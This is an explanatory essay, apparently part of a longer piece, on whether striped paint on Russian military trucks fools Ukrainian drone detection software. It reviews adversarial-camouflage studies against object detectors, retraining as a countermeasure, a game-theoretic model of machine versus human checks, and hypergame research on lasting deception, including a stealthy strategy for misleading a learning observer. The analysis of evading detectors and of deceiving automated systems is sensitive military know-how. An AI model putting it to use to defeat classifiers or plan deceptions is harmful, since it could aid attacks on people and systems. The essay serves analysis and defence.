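Researchers have tested computer-designed patterns on real cars. Di, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Does Adversarial Camouflage Really Work on Real Objects?*, covered a Peugeot 307 in printed matte film. The pattern was designed to defeat YOLOv3, an older detector, and had been made for a different car. They photographed the Peugeot with and without the film, outdoors, from several sides and distances and from a rooftop, and ran the 394 images through six widely used detectors:

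| Detector | Missed the plain car | Missed the covered car |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 3.9% | 17.0% |
| YOLOv8 | 4.7% | 10.5% |
| YOLO11 | 4.4% | 7.4% |
| RT-DETR | 0% | 2.5% |
| SSD | 14.1% | 12.7% |
| Faster R-CNN | 13.6% | 10.4% |

The pattern worked best on the oldest of the three YOLO detectors and less well on each later version. Two unrelated detectors missed the covered car slightly less often than the plain car. Di and colleagues attribute this partly to the week between the two sets of photographs, so differences of two or three points elsewhere in the table may not mean much either.

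In simulation, the same pattern had raised YOLOv5's misses from 29% to 60% and RT-DETR's from 13% to 63%. Most of that effect disappeared on the real car, and poor light weakened it further. In 200 images that Di and colleagues took between late afternoon and twilight, YOLOv5 missed the covered car only 7.6% of the time.

They also took 26 pictures from a small drone, and these are the most relevant to the Russian trucks. Different detectors labelled the car as a snowboard, a bottle or a mobile phone when it was seen from above. Di and colleagues infer that overhead views are especially vulnerable because the roof is fully covered and the wheels are hidden. That is plausible, but they report no miss rate for these pictures and no results for the plain car from above. Detectors trained mostly on ground-level photographs might have mislabelled the plain car too.

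The table may also understate the camouflage's effect on a weapon. Di and colleagues counted the car as found if the detector's confidence was above 0.25. In one picture counted as a failure, the camouflage still lowered the confidence from 0.90 to 0.74, which would have kept a drone that attacks only above 0.8 from attacking the car.

Lyu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Effective and Transferable Physical Camouflage against Multi-View BEV-based 3D Perception*, found a much larger effect on a different kind of software. They studied systems for self-driving cars that combine the views of six cameras into a map of the surroundings. They photographed a full-size Audi 150 times each in normal paint, an older pattern of theirs and a new one, then counted how many of the detections made in normal paint disappeared with each pattern. With the new pattern, the system it was designed against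 lost 50% of them. Three other systems lost 47%, 64% and 42%, an average of 51%, so the pattern worked about as well on systems it was not designed against. With the older pattern, which they had designed for detectors that use a single image, the four systems lost between 29% and 43%.

Part of the difference between the two studies may come from the scoring. Lyu and colleagues counted the car as detected only if the predicted box overlapped the true one by at least half, so the software may have picked up some of the "lost" cars but placed them slightly wrong. The systems are also related, since all of them build the same kind of map.

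Neither study closely matches the case of a Russian truck. Both used patterns that a computer had designed against particular software, whereas Newdick describes white paint over dark green or black, so in this respect the tests probably overstate what the stripes can do. But Di and colleagues used detectors trained on an enormous collection of everyday photographs, and military software often has much less training data. *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (Stein, Eker and colleagues, 2026), from the Dutch research organisation TNO, describes a detector trained on 360 photographs of 15 types of military vehicle, none of them camouflaged. On a measure that combines correct labels with accurate boxes, the detector scored 86.6 out of 100 for plain vehicles and 56.8 for camouflaged ones.

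The drop in score depended on the type of camouflage. Foliage lowered the score by more than 30 points and nets by about 26, because both break up a vehicle's outline. Multispectral covers, which change the surface but leave most of the shape visible, lowered it by about 11. Stripes also leave the shape visible, so they might have little effect on a detector that had learned to recognize trucks by shape, but much more on one that had learned to look for green paint and a Z.

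### Heat and other signals

Both tests on full-size cars used only ordinary cameras, so they don't show whether the effect carries over to other sensors. There is good reason to doubt that it carries over to thermal cameras, which Ukrainian drones reportedly use alongside ordinary ones. Marijan told France 24 that dazzle paint would offer very little protection if drones detect trucks mainly by heat, because stripes don't make an engine cooler. Nick Reynolds, a land-warfare researcher at RUSI, was less doubtful, saying the result depends on how the drone combines its two cameras and on whether the paint reduces the truck's heat signature or comes with thermal camouflage.

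In *Multispectral-Polarization-Infrared Multi-Aperture Camouflaged Vehicle Detection*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) mounted three kinds of camera on one drone. One recorded heat, another recorded 25 narrow bands of red and near-infrared light, and the third recorded polarisation, the direction in which light waves vibrate, which differs between painted metal and leaves. The researchers argue that camouflage cannot suppress all three signals at once. Each camera has its own detector, and the system compares the three results. On images where the vehicle filled at most about 0.03% of the picture, the system scored 82.7 on a more lenient version of the scale that Stein and colleagues used, and took 16 milliseconds.

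The vehicles in those images were camouflaged to blend in, and Wang and colleagues did not test dazzle patterns. Cameras of this kind probably cost more than a $6,000 Hornet, so they would better suit a reusable drone that finds trucks for cheaper ones to attack. Armies that buy camouflage are preparing for such sensors. Egger, writing for the Swiss procurement agency armasuisse, says traditional patterns are no longer enough against infrared and radar. In the summer of 2025, the agency spent two weeks testing systems designed to reduce a vehicle's signature across several spectral ranges.

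### How long a pattern lasts

Humphreys expected any particular paint job to have a "brief shelf life". Ukraine would have to retrain its software on thousands of images of painted vehicles, and Russia could then change the pattern, forcing Ukraine to retrain it again. A spokesperson for Brave1, a Ukrainian defence-innovation initiative, similarly told RFE/RL that Russian forces are "continuously testing new camouflage, and we are ...", but declined to give details.

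Moore had worried that this race would favour the painters, because programmers could spend a lot of time on one pattern and gain little once the next arrived. Suppose that software finds 30% of trucks in a new pattern and 90% after three weeks of retraining. If Russia repaints every six weeks, the software finds 60% on average. If it repaints every three weeks, the software stays at 30%. But Russia would have to repaint a whole fleet each time, and each pattern would have to differ enough from all the earlier ones to fool the retrained software.

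Recent work suggests that retraining may need fewer real photographs than Humphreys's "thousands". Lyu and colleagues retrained their systems on 500 simulated images of the camouflaged car. The camouflage had lowered the score of the system it was designed against from 0.62 to 0.19, and retraining brought the score back to 0.62. Another system's score fell from 0.72 to 0.29 and recovered only to 0.48. These results come from simulation, where Di and colleagues' pattern also looked much stronger than it was.

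Stein and colleagues trained their detector without photographs of real camouflaged vehicles. They used an image-editing model to add foliage, nets and covers to pictures of plain vehicles, and these edited pictures made up a quarter of the training data. The detector's score on camouflaged vehicles rose from 56.8 to 69.9, and its score on plain ones did not fall. The editing model could not produce convincing multispectral covers from a written description, and needed 14 real examples to learn from. Zebra stripes are easier to describe, and the bloggers had already published examples of them.

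Engineers can also prepare detectors for patterns that nobody has painted yet. When Stein and colleagues drew black bars across the training pictures, the score rose to 62.6. The bars looked nothing like camouflage, but they made the detector rely less on any one part of a vehicle's surface. Such training would slightly shorten the time each new pattern remains effective. If a pattern will soon stop working, Axelrod's timing rule favours using it at once.

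### A machine and a person on the same road

Brave1's spokesperson also said that a human always authorises a strike. If so, a striped truck has to get past two observers with different blind spots. An invented example shows what this does to the value of the paint. Suppose a drone force can let the software search alone, or have operators check the video as well. Operators cover less road and overlook some green trucks under trees, but they rarely miss a striped one. The table gives the share of trucks the force finds, which Russia wants to keep low:

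| | Plain trucks | Striped trucks |
|---|---|---|
| **Machine alone** | 90% | 30% |
| **With human checks** | 80% | 95% |

A force that doesn't know trucks can be striped sees only the column for plain trucks. Its perceptual game is missing an option, as the French staff's was in 1940. It lets the machine search alone because it expects to find 90% of the trucks that way instead of 80%. Russia knows the whole table and stripes every truck, so the force finds 30% and still believes it chose the better method.

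Once it learns about the stripes, it can switch to human checks and find 95%. Russia's best reply is to go back to plain trucks, of which the force finds 80%. The force then does better with the machine alone, at 90%, and Russia should bring back the stripes. No pair of fixed choices is stable, so both sides have to mix. If Russia stripes a share q of its trucks, the force finds:

Machine alone: 0.90 − 0.60q

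With human checks: 0.80 + 0.15q

These are equal when q = 0.10/0.75, or about 13%, and the force then finds 82% of the trucks whichever method it uses. To stop Russia from gaining by changing that share, the force should rely on the machine alone a fifth of the time and on human checks otherwise. It then finds 82% of both plain and striped trucks.

The observer found 90% of the trucks without stripes and 30% with them, a gain of 60 percentage points for Russia. Only 8 of those points remain when both sides know the game. The other 52, about 87% of the gain, came from the observer's ignorance of it.

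Retraining the software can increase the share of trucks that Russia should stripe at equilibrium. If engineers improve the software until it finds 80% of striped trucks, the force finds 86% of all trucks, but Russia should stripe 40% of its trucks instead of 13%. The force now relies on the software alone three fifths of the time, so the operators, who see stripes easily, are less of a danger to striped trucks. More striped trucks on the roads would therefore not be good evidence that the stripes were working well.

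The result depends heavily on whether the operators watch the video themselves, as the 95% figure assumes. If they only approve or reject what the software has flagged, they never see the trucks it misses. Human checks then find at most 30% of the striped trucks until engineers retrain the software or operators begin to watch the video. In that case Russia should stripe every truck, and it would gain just as much if the force knew all about the paint.

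A rule that a human authorises every strike can be met whether the operator watches the video or sees only the software's suggestions. The Radionavigation Lab wrote in July that people still fly the drones remotely, which suggests that they see the video. It also expects AI to take over more of the work as the number of drones grows. An operator who supervises ten Hornets cannot watch ten videos closely, and will depend more on the software to decide which trucks to look at.

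## When a mistaken equilibrium lasts: the cases compared

Game theorists define equilibrium in several ways for players who misread their situation, and the definitions differ mainly in what the players learn after they act. An operator who sees only the trucks that the software flags can believe for months that it flags nearly all of them, whereas the French mistake of 1940 lasted about three days of fighting.

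### What each side expected

In a hypergame Nash equilibrium, the players' choices form a Nash equilibrium in every player's perceptual game:

(a\*, b\*) ∈ N(G₁) ∩ N(G₂)

N(G₁) is the set of equilibria in player 1's game. At level 2, according to Trencsenyi and colleagues, the choices must also be an equilibrium in every game that one player attributes to another. A weaker definition requires only that a\* belong to some equilibrium of G₁ and b\* to some equilibrium of G₂, so the players may be acting on different equilibria. The names are confusing, because *Preservation of Misperceptions* (Sasaki and Kijima, 2008) uses "hyper Nash equilibrium" for the weaker kind and adds the word "stable" for the stricter one.

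Their example is a couple who choose separately between a boxing match and a concert. He prefers boxing and she prefers the concert, but both would rather be together than apart. Suppose he wrongly thinks she has no interest in boxing, and she wrongly thinks he has none in concerts. He goes to the concert to be with her, and she goes to the boxing match to be with him. This outcome meets only the weaker definition, and both find out immediately that something is wrong. If he thinks instead that she loves boxing, both go to the match, as each expected. Neither has any reason to change their beliefs, so they could go to boxing matches on every date. *Hypergames 101*, an introduction on the Alignment Forum, calls such an equilibrium "hypergame-preserving", and one that gives a player unexpected information "hypergame-destroying".

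Sasaki and Kijima add two conditions for the mistake to last indefinitely. The players must receive no information unless they look for it, and neither can be frustrated with the result. The mistake could end if a friend told him what she really likes, or if he noticed that she looked bored.

The player who is surprised may not be the one whose table is missing something. If Germany had not known in 1940 what the French table lacked, it would have attacked through Belgium, as France expected. Germany would then have been surprised to find the French army in the north instead of the centre, which would have given it a clue to what the French table was missing. Cheng, Chen and Hong (2021), in *Single-Leader-Multiple-Followers Stackelberg Security Game with Hypergame Framework*, distinguish strategic stability, in which no player wants to change its choice, from cognitive stability, in which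 no player doubts its view of the game. In this version of 1940, Germany would have wanted to change its choice and would have doubted its view of the game, while France would have done neither.

Sasaki and Kijima also prove that if the players know all the options and their own payoffs, and are wrong only about each other's preferences, every hypergame Nash equilibrium is also an equilibrium of the true game. This is because, given its own correct payoffs, each player's choice is a best reply to what the other player actually does, which is the definition of a Nash equilibrium.

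They do not discuss what this means for deception. All equilibria of a zero-sum game give the observer the same payoff, so in such a game an observer with a stable mistake of this kind does no worse than it would in equilibrium with full knowledge. A deception that keeps hurting the observer must work another way. The observer may be wrong about its own payoffs, for example by counting a burning dummy as a destroyed launcher, or it may not see the result at all.

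### What the observer never sees

*Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Fudenberg and Levine, 1993) defines an equilibrium in which each player chooses a best reply to its beliefs about the others, and those beliefs are correct about everything that happens in play. The beliefs may be wrong about what would happen if somebody acted differently, because nobody ever observes it.

The German divisions at Calais in 1944 came close to this. If the Germans kept them there because they believed that a second army would land once the divisions left, the absence of a landing did not refute the belief, since the divisions might have been keeping the Allies away. The Germans could have tested it only by moving the divisions. The case does not fit exactly, because the Germans also expected a second landing with the divisions in place. Each week without a landing was therefore some evidence against the belief,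 and by late July they had given it up.

The same events could have occurred in a Nash equilibrium, with a real Allied army waiting for the garrison to leave. Levine and Fudenberg gave conditions under which a self-confirming equilibrium always has the same outcome as some Nash equilibrium. *Strongly Consistent Self‐Confirming Equilibrium* (Kamada, 2010) disproved one of their theorems with a counterexample. A lasting false belief can therefore lead to outcomes that no Nash equilibrium would produce, even under conditions that had seemed to rule this out.

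An army that hunts trucks sees even less than these players, because it sees only the trucks it finds. Bakker, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2019), in *Hypergames and Cyber-Physical Security for Control Systems*, describe players in a stable hypergame as not knowing what they do not know. For an observer with a partial view, a mistaken belief can survive if it predicts the same observations as the truth:

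P(observations | believed game) = P(observations | true game)

Suppose 100 striped trucks use a road each day and the force's software finds 30% of them, so the force sees 30. If the force believes that about 33 trucks use the road and that its software finds 90% of them, it expects to see about 30. More days of the same data will never show which explanation is correct. The situation is not an equilibrium of the true game, because the force could do better by changing its method, but it can last as long as an equilibrium would.

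### Revising a belief after a surprise

When the observer does see a surprising move, it needs a rule for revising its beliefs. The control theorists Bahman Gharesifard and Jorge Cortés proposed one called swap learning. Each player ranks the outcomes by what it thinks the opponent prefers. If the opponent moves from one outcome to one ranked lower, the player swaps the two in its ranking.

In the example below, drones watch either a road or a forest track, and a truck column then chooses which to use. The observer initially believes the track is so bad that the trucks will stay on the road even if the drones are watching it. When the drones arrive over the road, the trucks leave it for the track.

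| Rank for the truck column | Observer's first belief | Belief after the swap | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Drones over track, trucks on road | Drones over track, trucks on road | Drones over track, trucks on road |
| 2 | Drones over road, trucks on road | Drones over road, trucks on track | Drones over road, trucks on track |
| 3 | Drones over road, trucks on track | Drones over road, trucks on road | Drones over track, trucks on track |
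| 4 | Drones over track, trucks on track | Drones over track, trucks on track | Drones over road, trucks on road |

The first belief puts two pairs of outcomes in the wrong order, and the swap corrects only one of them. The observer still thinks that the trucks would rather meet the drones on the road than on the track. No move by the trucks alone can correct this error, because the drones would have to move too. The error does no harm if the observer only needs to know how the trucks will respond to its drones.

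Gharesifard and Cortés (2010), in *Evolution of the perception about the opponent in hypergames*, prove that swap learning reduces the mismatch between a player's belief and the opponent's true preferences. This is because each swap lowers the number of pairs of outcomes that the player has in the wrong order. The swap corrects the pair that prompted it. For each outcome ranked between those two, it also corrects at least as many comparisons as it spoils, wherever that outcome truly belongs. With four outcomes there are six pairs, so the player can make at most six swaps.

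The rule can still undo what a player learned earlier. Suppose a player has seen the opponent move from b to a, and its list now runs a, b, c. If the opponent later moves from a to c, the swap produces c, b, a, which puts b above a again. Gharesifard and Cortés's modified rule always produces a consistent belief, but they can guarantee a smaller mismatch only for some hypergames.

Players can learn from repeated play and still hold mistaken beliefs. Kovach and colleagues report that repeated play between rational players who see every past outcome settles at an equilibrium. Some of these equilibria are "inconsistent", meaning that at least one player keeps expecting the other to move away. A player who notices this can take exploratory actions, such as sending a few drones where it expects no trucks. If only one player explores, play ends at an outcome that is rational for that player, but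 if both explore, they may cycle through the same outcomes.

Players can also stop learning too early. *Dynamic Hypergame for Task Assignment in Multi-platform Mobile Crowdsensing Under Incomplete Information* (2026) models competing platforms that assign data-collection tasks to phone users. The platforms revise their views of one another after each round and stop once the outcomes match their expectations, even if those views are wrong.

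The guarantee for swap learning also fails if the opponent acts against its own immediate interest. Gharesifard and Cortés (2011), in *Stealthy strategies for deception in hypergames with asymmetric information*, work out when a deceiver can exploit this. Suppose a weak bridge keeps loaded trucks off the road, and the observer correctly believes that they will stay on the track. When its drones arrive over the track, the deceiver sends a column of empty trucks down the road. Swap learning then replaces the observer's true belief with a false one, that the trucks will take the road whenever it watches the track. Because the observer most fears missing a convoy on the fast road, it moves its drones back there, and the loaded trucks use the track unobserved. In a worked example with 50 possible outcomes, the deceiver estimated a 52% chance of reaching a position from which it could make its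 misleading move, without surprising the observer on the way.

A surprised player can also change a correct belief and keep the mistaken one. Murooka and Yamamoto (2021), in *Misspecified Bayesian Learning by Strategic Players*, study long-run learning by players with a fixed bias, such as overconfidence. If stripes cut the number of trucks the software finds from 90 a day to 30, a force that never doubts the software will conclude that traffic has fallen by two thirds. That conclusion fits the data, and the force keeps its mistaken trust in the software.

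### The cases side by side

The table includes Stuxnet, the worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, because it deceived an automated system. Bakker and colleagues note that the worm fed the control system false data to disguise its activity and limited its attacks to avoid detection.

| Case | Who was mistaken, and about what | Did the outcome reveal it? | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| France, 1940 | The French command, about an attack through the Ardennes | Yes, when German troops crossed the Meuse | About three days of fighting |
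| Reese's two valleys (model) | Nobody was wrong about the game, but Purple could not tell whether a report was true | Yes, when Green attacked | One battle, though the doubt returns with the next report |
| Normandy, 1944 | The German command, about a second landing | Not at once, because a quiet coast fitted a landing still to come | About seven weeks after D-Day |
| Stuxnet | The control system and its staff, about what the centrifuges were doing | No, because false data hid it | 17 months |
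| Mislabelled depot (model) | The observer, about which place was the depot | Only when the convoy arrived | Until then |
| Decoy drones over Ukraine | Nobody was wrong about the game, but crews cannot tell which drones are armed | Often, but only after the shot | Since 2024 |
| Striped trucks, 2026 | Possibly the drones' software, about painted trucks | No, because a missed truck leaves no record | The paint was public within days; its effect on the software is unknown |

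The French mistake broke down fastest because Germany made a move that was missing from the French table. The quick breakdown hardly mattered to Germany, which needed the mistake to last only until its tanks were across the river. A deceiver who can win with one blow does not need a stable equilibrium. The Allies did need one in 1944, because they wanted the German divisions to stay put for weeks, and they chose a story that each uneventful day seemed to fit.

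The deception with decoy drones has lasted longest, and it doesn't depend on Ukrainian crews misunderstanding the game. They already know that some drones are decoys, so finding out that one was made of foam gives them no reason to treat the next one differently. Any recent decline in decoys is probably due to changed payoffs rather than to crews discovering the deception.

The striped trucks show the other way a mistake can end. The Ukrainians learned nothing from the trucks their software missed, but Russian bloggers published pictures of the trucks. The bloggers acted like the friend in Sasaki and Kijima's example, who supplies information that nobody looked for. Even when an army designs paint that the enemy's software misses, it may be unable to stop its own side from photographing it.

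The seven cases differ in too many ways to establish a rule. The selection is also biased towards short mistakes, because a deception that the observer never discovered would not be in the table.

### Deceived people and deceived machines

None of these cases includes a record of how long a military classifier stayed deceived, so the differences described below between machines and people are inferences from how classifiers work and from evidence about related systems.

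Missed detections probably outlast false alarms. After a strike, an army can carry out a damage assessment and may find that the target was plywood. It can then correct its view of the game, as the players in *Adaptation Procedure in Misinformation Games* (2024) do using the feedback they receive. If the software misses a truck, there is no strike and so nothing to inspect. The reports from Ukraine fit this pattern, since a brigade could describe a dummy launcher it had recognised, but nobody has published a count of missed trucks.

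But how long an error lasts also depends on how often it occurs. Suppose a force hits one decoy a day and its assessors recognise a fifth of them. They will discover the problem after five days on average. If the software also misses 100 trucks a day, and people who happen to watch the same roads notice 2% of these, they will notice two a day, so the force will probably learn about the misses first. Misses outlast false alarms only if they are rare or if nobody searches independently of the software.

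Some false alarms also go undetected. Bakker and colleagues model an automated controller that must keep a system within certain limits. If an attacker misleads it into using a stricter limit than the real one, the system costs more to run, but the cost exactly matches the controller's prediction. A dummy air-defence battery could have the same effect on a drone's route planner. The drone takes a longer route, uses as much fuel as planned, and never gets close enough for its camera to show that the battery is fake.

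A deployed classifier also does not become more likely to flag possible deception, however many decoys it has mislabelled. Its operators have to suspect the deception themselves, or engineers have to add software that monitors the classifier.

This seems less of a disadvantage given the evidence from 1944. The Germans could have grown suspicious of their agents but mostly didn't, apparently because they found innocent explanations for the false reports. A monitor with a fixed threshold has no way to explain errors away.

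A simple check would also show what share of trucks the software misses. Suppose operators search a stretch of road without seeing the software's output and find 40 trucks, of which the software found 12, or 30%. Allowing for sampling error, the true detection rate on such trucks could be anywhere from roughly 16% to 44%, far below the 90% that the force believed. The force does not need to know how many trucks use the road. The check can still overstate the software's detection rate, because trucks that both the operators and the software miss are not in the sample.

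Copies of a network share its errors. If ten drones each had an independent 30% chance of detecting a striped truck, at least one would detect it 97% of the time. Ten drones with the same software and much the same view would do little better than one, and their agreement that a road is empty would be weak evidence that it is. Mixing networks should help, since the pattern on Di and colleagues' car had no effect on two unrelated detectors. But Lyu and colleagues' pattern also worked against systems it was not designed to fool, so different networks can still share errors.

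People share errors too. In 1940 one plan sent the best French and British divisions into Belgium, whatever individual officers thought of it. German analysts compared reports from several agents in Britain, but the same British committee had approved all of them. An army can measure how far two networks' errors overlap by running both on the same images, but it cannot test two staffs this way.

Because the copies are identical, one update can correct all of them. The Germans had no such correction in 1944, and their belief in the invented army group faded at different times in different places.

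An update may correct only part of the error, as happened with one of the systems that Lyu and colleagues retrained. A drone already deployed with an older network keeps making the same error until someone updates it. Bakker and colleagues also warn that an update to an industrial control system can introduce new errors into one that worked, and that operators may be unable to take the system offline to install it.

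A sudden correction also alerts the deceiver. If every drone starts finding striped trucks in the same week, Russia can infer that Ukraine has retrained its software, and it can repaint the trucks. Ukraine might therefore do better to hold back a finished update until a large convoy is on the road, for the same reason that the British saved their double agents for the invasion.
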